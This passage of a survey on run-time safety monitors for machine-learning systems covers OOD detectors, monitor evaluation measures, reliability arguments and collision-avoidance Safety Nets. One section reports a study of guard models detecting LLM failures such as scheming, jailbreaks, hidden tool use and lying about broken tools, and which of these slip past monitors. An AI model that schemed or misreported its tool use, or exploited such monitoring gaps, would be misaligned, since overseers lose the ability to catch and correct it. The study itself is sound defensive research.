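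Distances are less reliable in a network with hundreds or thousands of features. *CORE* (2026) explains that the estimate of Σ can become unreliable there, and that a few training points can become the nearest neighbours of disproportionately many inputs, which makes some unfamiliar inputs look close to the training data. In its tests, detectors that use class scores gave the most consistent results across kinds of network. A distance also can't reveal a difference that the features don't record. If a road-sign network responds only to shape and colour, a round red advertisement may produce much the same features as a sign.

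### Which detector is best?

All five detectors date from 2017 to 2022, and later work has mostly refined them. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared about 40 methods and found that none performed best on every dataset. Its main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a detector rates a random unfamiliar input as stranger than a random familiar one. It works like the C-statistic for GRACE, and guessing gives 50%.

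The table gives their AUROC results in percent. "Similar" images are those that detectors find hard to tell from the training classes.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, similar | ImageNet, similar | ImageNet, very different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.0 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Energy score | 87.6 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 90.6 | 71.1 | 90.2 |

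Nearest-neighbour distance was the best of the four on the small images of CIFAR-10 but worse than plain confidence on similar ImageNet photographs, where Mahalanobis distance was barely better than guessing.

By 2026, modified versions of Mahalanobis distance were the best detectors or close to it. One scales every feature vector to the same length before measuring, so that only its direction counts. Another subtracts the distance between the input and the centre of the training data as a whole. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested 21 detectors on eight image classifiers. These versions were the best choice for six of the classifiers, but their advantage over the next-best detector was only about two or three percentage points in the cases they report.

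Rozumnyi and colleagues took their test images from ImageNet's validation set. Annotators had found images there that belonged to none of the 1,000 classes, such as a photo of a Denison barb, a fish, labeled "electric ray". The researchers kept 655 images whose true subject they could identify. These images came from the same collection process as the familiar ones, so a detector couldn't use differences in collection to tell them apart.

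With each threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, even the best combination of classifier and detector accepted 64.4% of unfamiliar ones. Older tests look much easier. With one strong classifier, the best detector accepted 1.2% of plant photographs and 16.9% of images from NINCO, a hand-checked collection from 2023, but 65.0% of the new images. A good result on one collection is therefore weak evidence of how a detector will do on a closely related object that nobody expected.

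Models that compare images with text did better when the researchers gave them names for things outside the 1,000 classes. The best of these systems still accepted 51% of the unfamiliar images when given about 20 related names per class from a language model, but only 6% when given the correct names of the test objects. The models' features could therefore separate the images, but only if the researchers knew in advance which unfamiliar objects would appear.

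The ranking of detectors also depends on how the input differs from the training data. Azeem and colleagues compared 19 detectors on a small network for handwritten digits. GradNorm, which uses the network's gradients, was the best at detecting random noise, with an AUROC of 89%. It scored 0% on digits with inverted colours because it ranked them as more familiar than the normal digits. Mahalanobis distance scored 100% on the inverted digits but only 66% on noise. An engineer who expects faulty cameras should therefore test detectors on images from faulty cameras rather than choose one by its average rank.

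### Unfamiliar inputs or wrong answers?

*VOLTA* (2026) recounts an earlier finding that many detectors are better than softmax confidence at recognising unfamiliar inputs but worse at separating right from wrong predictions on familiar ones.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that monitors should aim at the mistakes. They define the scope of a model f as the inputs on which it is correct:

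D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)},

where Ω(x) is the true answer. An ideal monitor accepts every input in this set and rejects every other. A monitor that perfectly recognised unfamiliar inputs would do something else. It would reject unfamiliar inputs that the model classifies correctly, and it would accept familiar ones that the model gets wrong.

They also object that "unfamiliar" has no clear boundary. As they made CIFAR-10 images brighter, one network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then to 55.2% and 37.9%. Someone has to decide at what brightness the images stop belonging to the training distribution, and the results of an OOD test depend on that decision. When the true label is known, it is easier to tell whether a prediction is wrong than whether an image is out of distribution.

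To test how much the difference matters, Guérin and colleagues paired each of three image collections with nine sets of unfamiliar images, which included new kinds of object, changes such as blur, and deliberate attacks. With two networks, this made 54 scenarios. They first simulated a perfect OOD monitor by using the known labels for "familiar" and "unfamiliar". This monitor missed over 7% of the network's errors in more than half of the tests with new kinds of object, where it should do well because a network is always wrong about an object outside its classes. It did worse on altered images and attacks.

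That 7% depends on how many unfamiliar images the test contains. Suppose a network is wrong on 50 of 1,000 familiar images. If the test adds 1,000 images of new kinds of object, all of which the network gets wrong, a perfect OOD monitor catches 1,000 of the 1,050 errors and misses about 5%. If the test adds only 50 such images, the monitor misses half of the errors. Where new objects are rare, most errors may come from familiar inputs, which would make the argument of Guérin and colleagues stronger than it appears from their own figure.

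They then compared six real detectors and found that the ranking depended on what the detectors had to identify. A box monitor clearly caught the largest share of the networks' errors, but it showed no such advantage in identifying unfamiliar images.

A monitor meant to recognise the training data should be built from all the training images, but when the aim is to catch errors, there is no reason to treat misclassified images as normal. One of the networks misclassified 127 of its own 50,000 training images, and in a box monitor a few such outliers can stretch the box considerably. Leaving out misclassified images raised the average share of errors caught slightly, from 75% to 77%, while the share of alarms that were justified stayed at about 68%.

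But a correct answer on an unfamiliar input may be luck. A network's measured accuracy applies to inputs like those in its test set. If it reads 99% of European road signs correctly, we still don't know how often it will read Chinese ones correctly. If it happens to get one right, rejecting that answer would be a mistake by the standard of Guérin and colleagues, but nobody had grounds to rely on it when the network gave it.

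Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) take a similar position in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*. An argument that a system is safe assumes particular operating conditions, so it offers no guarantee outside them. They accept that an unfamiliar input isn't necessarily dangerous, and criticise researchers who treat "familiar" and "safe" as the same thing. They also warn that detecting the hardest cases, inputs that look like the training data but mean something different, remains an open problem. Safety authorities favour monitoring. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), for example, includes the model's input among the things to monitor.

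Like the network it checks, an OMS monitor can be unreliable on inputs unlike the training data. Engineers can measure its detection rate only on errors they have collected, and its signals come from a network that may behave unpredictably on unfamiliar inputs. In Dario and colleagues' landing experiment, a box monitor missed most of the errors on very noisy pictures, while a simple check of the pictures' properties caught all of them.

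Both sides can be right because they are answering different questions. Engineers should count errors to find out whether a monitor catches a model's known kinds of error, but they also need some measure of how similar an input is to the training data to decide whether that count applies to it. Three of the four people who wrote the 2022 paper also helped write the 2026 framework, which runs a separate OOD monitor before the OMS monitor.

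A run-time check can also use an input's familiarity to predict errors, instead of judging the input on familiarity alone. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) describes work by Torpmann-Hagen and others that feeds several OOD scores, including softmax confidence, energy and nearest-neighbour distance, into a model that predicts how large the network's error will be. An unfamiliar input then triggers an alarm only if inputs with similar scores have tended to produce large errors. The model still has to learn that relationship from past examples.

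### Monitoring a network's internal features

Most detectors check whether a network's internal values are unusual without identifying what they represent. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, built a monitor that checks for particular features. Their network locates the four corners of a runway in a picture, and the monitor tests whether the network has detected enough signs of a runway to do so.

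The network divides each picture into 256 patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers. Valentin and colleagues used an algorithm to find 512 recurring patterns, or "atoms", in these descriptions, so that combining at most eight atoms closely approximates the description of any patch. The training pictures came from four sources, including a flight simulator and satellite maps. They classed an atom as content if it appeared about equally often in all four sources, because it probably represented something common to runway approaches. They classed it as style if it appeared mainly in one or two, because it was then more likely to reflect the colours or textures of those sources. In the examples they inspected, content atoms responded to runway markings, runway edges and the horizon.

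The monitor records only whether each atom is present. If aⱼ is 1 when atom j is present and 0 when it is absent, the estimated probability that the picture is within the model's scope is

σ(b + β₁a₁ + … + β₅₁₂a₅₁₂),

where σ is the logistic function from the start of this section. The researchers required b to be zero or negative and every βⱼ to be zero or positive. A picture with none of the relevant atoms therefore counts as out of scope, and the presence of an atom can never count against it. This makes an alarm easier to explain than a large Mahalanobis distance, because an engineer can list the expected atoms that are missing.

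In one version, the monitor used only 34 of the 512 atoms, and 78% of those were content atoms. It achieved an AUROC of 0.96 in separating pictures that contained the runway from pictures in which all four of its corners were out of view.

That test is easier than catching real errors. The researchers made both kinds of picture by cropping the same photographs, and they trained the monitor on examples of both. The result shows that the monitor can recognise a missing runway, but not whether it can recognise a badly placed corner when the runway is in view. Such errors matter because, according to the paper, an error of more than two pixels can put the estimated position of the aircraft off by hundreds of metres. The network's typical error was 1.9 pixels, and some errors were much larger.

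The split into content and style is also a limited guide to accuracy, because a network can rely mainly on the right features and still use them less precisely than another. Content atoms accounted for 82% of the reliance in a network pretrained on other images and 80% in one trained from scratch, but their typical errors on new pictures were 1.9 and 3.2 pixels, respectively.

### Unfamiliar failures in language models

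A guard model is a classifier that reads a conversation between a user and a language model and decides whether it is unsafe. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) studied whether an OOD detector can help with kinds of failure that the guard model has never encountered.

Commercial guard models have been trained on so many examples that it is hard to find a kind of failure that is new to them. So Feng and colleagues trained their own guard models on 85,164 conversations that left out certain known kinds of failure, and tested them on those kinds. Their benchmark, MOOD, has seven such test sets. In one, a language model tries to use a missing or broken tool and tells the user that the tool worked. The training conversations contain only successful tool use, so a guard model can wrongly learn that tool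 use is always safe.

They tried several OOD detectors alongside the guard model. The Mahalanobis detector uses the guard model's own internal values. Another uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts the text, which tends to be high for unusual text. They combined the scores as

guard score + λ × OOD score,

and chose the largest λ that didn't reduce the detection of familiar unsafe conversations. Every method had the same budget for false alarms, 1% of familiar safe conversations. The table gives the percentage of unsafe conversations detected with a model of 9 billion parameters.

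| Test set | Guard alone | Guard + Mahalanobis | Guard + Mahalanobis + perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Controlling the user | 82.7 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9 | 53.8 | 59.9 |
| Jailbreaks (prompts that get round safety training) | 46.3 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 47.7 | 51.4 |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Lying about missing or broken tools | 0.6 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
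| Insecure code | 0.0 | 1.8 | 0.6 |

The paper reports that the average rose from 38.8% to 45.7% with both detectors, but those averages include the familiar conversations in the first row. For the seven unfamiliar kinds alone, the average rose from 31.3% to 39.2%, a gain of 7.9 percentage points rather than 6.9.

Both detectors helped with jailbreaks, but every combination caught less than a tenth of the cases in the last three rows. Perplexity is averaged over the whole conversation, so a single false statement about a tool barely changes it. Mahalanobis distance gave the largest improvement over the guard model alone when the conversations' internal values lay away from the line along which familiar safe and unsafe conversations differ.

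A larger guard model also did better, but adding OOD detection improved results with less computation. Among models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, the smallest with its best combination of detectors matched or outperformed the largest alone, which is about 20 times its size. Mahalanobis distance adds little computation because it uses values the guard model has already produced. Perplexity requires running a second language model, but two small models are still much smaller than one with 32 billion parameters.

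Five guard models together scored 37.1% on the paper's average, slightly worse than one model alone. Their scores were highly correlated, so they rarely disagreed about an unfamiliar conversation.

More varied training data helped only sometimes. Feng and colleagues trained guard models on six of the seven unfamiliar kinds of failure and tested them on the one left out. For hidden tool use and scheming, this worked much better than pooling the detections of separate models, each trained on one of the six. For most of the other kinds, the two methods performed similarly.

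The combined monitors also raised alarms about harmless conversations. When the researchers translated safe conversations into Swahili, the guard model alone flagged none of them, but adding Mahalanobis distance raised that to 98.4%. The 1% limit on false alarms had applied only to familiar conversations. Adding 20 Swahili examples to the detector's training data cut the false alarms to 7.6% and left the detection of unsafe conversations unchanged. Perplexity was less sensitive to the change of language. With only perplexity added, the guard model flagged 10.9% of the Swahili conversations without any such examples.

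## How is it measured whether a run-time monitor makes a system safer?

A monitor that rejects every input misses no errors, and one that accepts every input raises no false alarms. Neither is any use, so engineers have to count both kinds of mistake. In this made-up example, a model makes 1,000 predictions and gets 100 of them wrong:

| | Monitor rejects | Monitor accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Model wrong | 70 (caught errors) | 30 (missed errors) |
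| Model right | 90 (false alarms) | 810 (usable answers) |

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, define three measures. In the simplest version, each is a share of all predictions:

- Safety gain is the share that are caught errors: 70 of 1,000, or 0.07.
- Residual hazard is the share that are missed errors: 30 of 1,000, or 0.03.
- Availability cost is the share that are false alarms: 90 of 1,000, or 0.09.

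Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the model's own error rate, which is 0.10 here. Dividing the safety gain by that rate gives the share of errors the monitor catches, which is 70%.

The Coimbra robustness check can be scored the same way. By the counts given earlier for 460 patients, it had a safety gain of 0.09, a residual hazard of 0.36 and an availability cost of 0.08. It caught 20% of GRACE's wrong labels and rejected 14% of the right ones. But in these figures an unnecessary high-risk label counts as much as a missed heart attack. If the only hazard is a low-risk label for a patient who then has a heart attack or dies, the safety gain is zero, because all six of those labels passed the check.

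The general version of the three measures allows for such differences by replacing "right" and "wrong" with one score for safety and another for progress with the task. Safety gain is the average safety with the monitor minus the average safety without it. Residual hazard is how far the monitored system falls short of the safety of one with a perfect model, and availability cost is the progress lost by adding the monitor.

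### Choosing how much to reject

Most monitors give each prediction a suspicion score and reject those above a threshold. Here is the same imaginary model with three thresholds:

| Threshold | Errors caught | False alarms | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 100% | 10.0% |
| Lenient | 40 | 20 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 94% | 6.4% |
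| Middle | 70 | 90 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 84% | 3.6% |
| Strict | 90 | 360 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.36 | 55% | 1.8% |

Coverage is the share of predictions that the monitor accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among those. Plotting selective risk against coverage for every threshold gives a risk-coverage curve. In this example, moving from the middle threshold to the strict one catches 20 more errors and adds 270 false alarms.

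Selective risk is the right figure for a patient whose prediction the monitor has already accepted. To compare methods, researchers also average it over all thresholds. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) criticise this average in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* for giving too much weight to errors on the most confident predictions. Among 100 predictions, an error on the most confident one adds about seven times as much to the average as an error on the 50th.

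Traub and colleagues instead average the share of all predictions that are missed errors, which is the residual hazard if every error counts equally. The most confident error then counts only about twice as much as the 50th. In their tests of 13 confidence scores, this measure substantially changed the rankings on five of six datasets.

### A good AUROC and a bad threshold

AUROC, the usual measure for the detectors in the previous section, also summarizes performance across all thresholds. For a monitor that looks for errors, it is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong prediction gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen right one. A deployed monitor uses only one threshold, and the monitor with the higher AUROC may perform worse at that threshold.

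Suppose a model gets 100 predictions right and 10 wrong. Monitor P gives its highest scores to ten of the right predictions, followed by all ten wrong ones. Each wrong prediction outranks 90 of the 100 right ones, so P has an AUROC of 0.90. Monitor Q gives its highest scores to eight of the wrong predictions and its lowest to the other two, so its AUROC is 0.80. If the operators can tolerate five false alarms and set the threshold accordingly, P catches no errors and Q catches eight.

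Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) give a real example in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*. They tested ODIN, a detector based on softmax confidence, with a network trained on CIFAR-10. Its AUROC was 99.1% for one collection of unfamiliar images and 89.9% for another, which contained photographs of house numbers. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, the detector missed 4.3% of the first collection and 50.9% of the second.

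AUROC also doesn't show how many false alarms people will have to handle. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*, a 2026 audit of detectors for unusual events in surveillance video, set each threshold to catch 90% of the unusual frames. The median false-alarm rate was about 32,000 an hour, and about 26,000 even when training and test videos came from the same dataset.

For a system that acts over time, an alarm must also come early enough to help. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) measures this separately from AUROC. A monitor should also do better than a trivial rule. *EgoOddball* (2026) compares alarms for robot failures with a clock that reads no sensors and raises an alarm when a run has lasted too long. If failed runs tend to be long, the clock can look like a good failure detector.

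### Setting the threshold before the threat is known

Engineers have to set the threshold with whatever labelled data they have. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, tested how much this choice depends on foreseeing what will go wrong. They used the image collections, networks and nine threats (new objects, altered images and attacks) from Guérin and colleagues' comparison of six detectors, described earlier. With four of those detectors, this made 24 monitors. Each monitor had to reject the network's wrong predictions on a mixture of ordinary images and one threat.

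The researchers tuned each threshold on four different sets of data:

- ordinary images only;
- ordinary images and examples of the threat in the test;
- ordinary images and examples of the eight other threats;
- ordinary images and examples of all nine threats.

Thresholds worked best when the tuning data contained the threat the monitor would later face and no other threats. When the data already contained the other eight threats, adding that one made no significant difference. Dang and colleagues conclude that engineers who don't know which threat to expect should tune on ordinary images alone. In an example they examined, the mixture of threats spread out the scores of both right and wrong predictions, so the best threshold for the mixture worked poorly for the actual threat.

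The best option is also the least realistic, because engineers who had examples of a threat would normally add them to the network's training data, and monitors are mainly meant for threats that nobody foresaw. Published results may therefore be too optimistic if researchers chose the threshold with data like the test data. The study's main comparisons use ranks, so they show which tuning data worked better but not by how much.

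The quantity that engineers maximise when setting the threshold also matters. Dang and colleagues first used F1, but in 116 of 864 experiments the resulting threshold rejected everything. If 80% of the tuning examples are errors, a monitor that rejects everything has an F1 of 0.89. They then tried the geometric mean of the share of errors caught and the share of right predictions accepted. This mean is zero for a monitor that rejects everything, and maximising it gave a better balance than the common convention of accepting 95% of right predictions. They also tried F1 with roughly equal numbers of errors and right predictions, which caught more errors but raised more false alarms.

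### From wrong predictions to accidents

A wrong prediction doesn't always cause harm, and a false alarm can disrupt far more than one prediction. Guerin and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated car that uses a neural network to detect pedestrians. In each run, a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. The monitor checks the contrast of the camera image and whether detected objects appear implausibly suddenly, and any alarm stops the car for the rest of the run. They ran the scene 53 times with disturbances such as smoke, rain and sun flare.

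| What counts | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection errors in single images | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

Judged image by image, the monitor caught three quarters of the errors and raised few false alarms. But it prevented only about four of eight accidents and reduced driving time by 80%. Each run lasted 220 images. If false alarms occurred at random on 6.5% of images, the first would come after about 15 images on average, and the car would then stand still for the remaining 205.

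False alarms can also make a system less safe. In another of their tests, a drone has to make an emergency landing, and the monitor rejects landing zones that seem to contain roads or buildings. If the monitor rejects every zone, the drone opens a parachute wherever it is. Rejecting a good zone can therefore lead to a worse landing, and the safety gain can be negative. The simple formulas don't account for this because they treat every rejection as safe.

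*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) describes a similar result for AI agents. A program that predicted failures well in recorded runs still reduced the agents' success rate when it was allowed to intervene, because it disrupted runs that would have succeeded. The most direct test is therefore to run the same scenarios with and without the monitor, as in several studies that *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) reviews.

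### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

Dario and colleagues used the three measures to test their combination of ODD, OOD and OMS monitors on the runway detector from the previous section. They trained the detector on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. They counted an error if the detector missed the runway, marked something else or placed the outline too inaccurately. It made an error on 20.2% of the test images.

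The monitors worked in series, so an image had to pass all of them:

1. The ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and angles against the limits of the design domain.
2. The OOD monitor measured brightness, saturation, the variety of pixel values and the number of edges. It rejected images with an extreme value for any of these, compared with the training images.
3. The OMS monitor was a box monitor built from the network's last-layer values for correct detections in training.

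The last two columns below follow from the published figures.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 100% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 80% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 81% | 19.9% |
| OMS | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 89% | 18.1% |
| ODD + OMS | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 72% | 17.6% |
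| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 59% | 17.7% |

Dario and colleagues emphasise that the three monitors complement each other, because together they caught nearly half of the errors, while each alone caught about a fifth. However, together they also rejected 41% of all images. Rejecting 41% at random would have given a safety gain of 0.082, not far below the 0.097 the monitors achieved. The detector was wrong on 17.7% of the images that passed all three monitors, compared with 20.2% of all images. Only the OMS monitor did much better than chance on its own.

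This is a harsh way to judge the ODD monitor. Engineers may want it to reject every image from outside the design domain, even when the detector is right, but each rejection of a correct output lowers the measured availability. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

They then damaged the test images with five kinds of corruption at three levels each. With the heaviest noise, the detector was wrong on 81.6% of images. The OOD monitor caught all these errors, but only by rejecting every image. With a moderate frosted-glass blur, the monitor rejected only 19% of images, about the same share as without any blur, and missed 85% of the errors.

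The OMS monitor did worst on heavy noise, where it accepted 94% of the wrong answers but only 54% of the right ones. It examines the network's values for each runway the network detects, so it probably had nothing to examine when noise hid the runway completely.

### When model and monitor fail together

A dangerous error gets through only if the model is wrong and the monitor accepts the answer:

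P(missed error) = P(model wrong) × P(monitor accepts, given that the model is wrong).

The monitor's average rate of acceptance or failure can replace the second factor only if the monitor and the model fail independently. This is doubtful when both learned from the same data or when the monitor uses the model's internal values, because a gap in the training data can then cause the model's error and also make the monitor classify the input as normal.

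Software engineers had already met this problem in N-version programming, where separate teams write programs to the same specification and the system uses the majority's answer. The method relies on the programs failing independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption by running 27 independently written versions of a program on a million tests each. The versions were individually very reliable, but two or more failed on the same test much more often than independence would predict.

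This can happen even if the programmers never share a mistake directly, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each of two programs fails on a random tenth of those and on nothing else. Each program then fails on 1 input in 1,000, and both fail on a hundredth of the hard inputs, or 1 input in 10,000. That is 100 times the 1 in a million expected if their failures were independent.

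Knight and Leveson concluded that engineers can still use several versions but must allow for versions failing together. The blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people are experimenting with the method again because language models have made extra versions easy to produce. Knight and Leveson's experiment is still relevant because versions from the same language model may well share mistakes.

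Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify the assumption of independence at the very low failure rates required of life-critical software.

### A second channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a way to avoid assuming that failures are independent. They consider a system with two channels, A and B, either of which can bring it to a safe state, for example by shutting down a reactor. Channel A is complex and probably has faults. Channel B is so simple, and its engineers have analysed it so thoroughly, that it may have none. The argument uses four terms:

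- A demand is an occasion on which the system has to act.
- The probability of failure on demand, pfd_A, is the chance that A fails on a randomly chosen demand.
- B is perfect if it would never fail in operation, however long it was in use.
- The probability of non-perfection, pnp_B, is the chance that B is not perfect.

The result is

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ pfd_A × pnp_B.

The system fails only if both channels fail. B can fail only if it is imperfect, so every system failure requires A to fail and B to be imperfect. Whether B is perfect is a fact about the whole program and doesn't vary from one demand to the next. If we know the probability that A fails on a demand and the probability that B is imperfect, a failure of A therefore gives no further information about whether B is perfect, and we can multiply the two probabilities. The product is an upper limit on the probability that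 the system fails on a demand, because it assumes the worst case, in which an imperfect B fails every time A does.

If A fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and there is a 1% chance that B is imperfect, the limit is 1 in 100,000. This limit is an average that includes the 99% chance that B has no fault. If B does have a fault, the system might exceed the limit and fail as often as A alone, once in 1,000 demands.

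Multiplying the two probabilities is no longer safe when engineers are unsure of them. Suppose they think it equally likely that the project went well, making the probabilities 0.001 and 0.01, or badly, making them 0.01 and 0.1. The averages are 0.0055 and 0.055, whose product is about 0.0003. The correct limit is the average of the two products, about 0.0005, because a problem in the project would probably affect both channels. Littlewood and Rushby show that, under plausible assumptions, estimates of three quantities are enough to calculate a limit that allows for this, and they extend the analysis to false alarms. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later considered a channel B that is only "quasi-perfect" in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*.

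The learned monitors described so far can't serve as channel B for catching a model's errors, because tests have already found errors that they miss. The ODD monitor for the landing aircraft has a better chance of being perfect at its narrower task. It compares a few numbers with fixed limits, so engineers could plausibly prove that it rejects every recorded position outside them. That proof would depend on accurate position sensors, and it wouldn't rule out a misplaced runway outline when the aircraft is within the limits.

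### How many trials are enough?

Suppose a system has a failure rate of p and runs n independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
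| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion |

If each trial is an hour of operation, the last row is about 340,000 years. A single failure raises the upper limit to about 4.7/n, so the engineers then need over 50% more trials to reach the same limit.

To measure how often a monitor misses errors, engineers need a sample of the model's errors, which may be rare. To show that a monitor misses fewer than 1% of errors, they need a sample of about 300, and the monitor must catch every one. If the model is wrong once in 1,000 predictions, collecting that sample takes about 300,000 labelled predictions.

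The Coimbra check caught none of GRACE's six missed events. By the exact formula, this result is consistent with a long-run catch rate of up to 39% for such errors.

The trials also have to be independent and resemble future use. Dario and colleagues kept all images of a runway on the same side of the split between training and validation data because images of the same runway are so similar. If a detector's errors depend mainly on the runway, their 2,212 test images count as closer to 79 independent trials. With no errors, the upper limit would be about 0.14% for 2,212 independent trials but 3.7% for 79. Retraining the model or changing the threshold creates a new system, to which earlier trials may not apply.

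The two-channel limit can reduce the amount of testing. Showing that a system fails less than once in 100,000 demands takes about 300,000 failure-free trials. If engineers can justify an estimate of 1% for the chance that channel B is imperfect, they need to show only that channel A fails less than once in 1,000 demands, which takes about 3,000 trials. They have to justify the 1% mainly by B's simplicity and by what they can prove about B before deployment. They can't get it by counting failures as they do for A, because B is a single program that is either perfect or not.

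## Can proof before deployment and checks at run time be combined?

A lookup table is about the simplest second channel a safety system can have. It stores an answer for each listed input, and engineers can inspect every entry. Researchers have used an existing lookup table for aircraft collision avoidance to compensate for a neural network's mistakes.

The table belongs to ACAS X, a family of systems that advise pilots or unmanned aircraft how to avoid other aircraft. Its developers modelled encounters as a Markov decision process, in which each manoeuvre changes the probabilities of what happens next. From this model they computed a score for every advisory in every listed situation, and the system issues the advisory with the highest score. ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, has five advisories: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

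Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, report that the ACAS Xu table takes over 2 GB even after its developers thinned it out about 180-fold. A current flight management computer has 512 MB of memory. Neural networks can approximate the table in much less space, and *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) describes a set of 45 networks that takes 2.4 MB. But an approximation can give a wrong advisory, which could turn the aircraft towards the intruder.

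### Deciding in advance which model answers

Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, combined a network with part of the table, a design now known as a Safety Net. It works as follows:

1. Engineers divide the input space into boxes whose corners are entries in the table.
2. For each box, they list the advisories that the table gives at the corners.
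3. A verifier works out which advisories the network could give anywhere in the box. The box passes if all of them are on the list.
4. The engineers store the table entries for every box that doesn't pass.
5. In flight, a simple check looks up whether the current input lies in a stored box. If it does, the table answers. Otherwise the network does.

Boxes that the verifier cannot decide also go into the store, so an incomplete verifier wastes some memory but doesn't weaken the guarantee.

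Like the Coimbra system, a Safety Net is an ensemble of two models, but engineers verify the choice between them before the first flight. In use, it looks up the result of an earlier search, whereas the Coimbra system runs a new search for each patient. Engineers judge the network against the Safety Net's fallback, so the fallback is always right by that standard.

This avoids the problem with unsound cascades, in which no model's certificate covered a switch to another model. The network and the table both meet the same requirement wherever the system uses them, so switching between them can't violate that requirement. The advisory may still change after a small movement of either aircraft, because the table's advisories also change this way.

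The first study was limited to horizontal manoeuvres between aircraft with no vertical separation left, flying at fixed speeds of 438 and 414 feet per second, which left three inputs and 304,000 boxes. DeepPoly, a fast but incomplete verifier, checked all the boxes in about 15 minutes. Two slower tools, Reluplex and Planet, then took two to three days to check the boxes it left undecided. The two network designs that Damour and colleagues selected agreed with the table in 95.4% and 95.8% of cases, and the stored extracts took only 162 kB and 39 kB. If the speeds could vary, there would be about 37 million boxes, and at the same rate the slower tools would need eight months or more.

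### Checking every point on a grid

In August 2026, Christensen and colleagues published Safety Nets for two simplified open-source systems. HCAS gives horizontal advisories and VCAS gives vertical ones. Both systems come from Julian and Kochenderfer's *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019).

In the 2026 study, Christensen and colleagues ran the networks on every grid point in the table instead of using a verifier, and stored the correct advisory wherever a network was wrong. The aim was to memorise a known table rather than predict new cases, so they also trained the networks on every grid point, and overfitting, normally a fault, was useful.

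| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points in total | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The VCAS average may be due to one badly trained network. In the study's wider trials, a typical VCAS network left a much smaller share of exceptions than a typical HCAS network. If one of the nine final networks were wrong on 20% of its points, that alone would produce the average in the table.

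Christensen and colleagues compare these totals with the 4 GiB of memory that ACAS X needs, which gives reductions of about 860-fold for HCAS and 18-fold for VCAS. But HCAS and VCAS have much smaller tables than the full system. HCAS, for example, fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second. Compared with their own tables, which would take about 41 MiB for HCAS and 1,250 MiB for VCAS at four bytes per score, the reductions are about ninefold and sixfold.

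Even that comparison favors the Safety Nets, because they return only the winning advisory. A plain list of the winning advisories in grid order, at one byte each, would take 2.1 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS. Both lists are smaller than the Safety Nets and, like them, match the table exactly. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format for the exceptions would reduce the VCAS Safety Net to about 20 MiB, but packing two advisories into each byte would reduce the plain VCAS list to 17 MiB.

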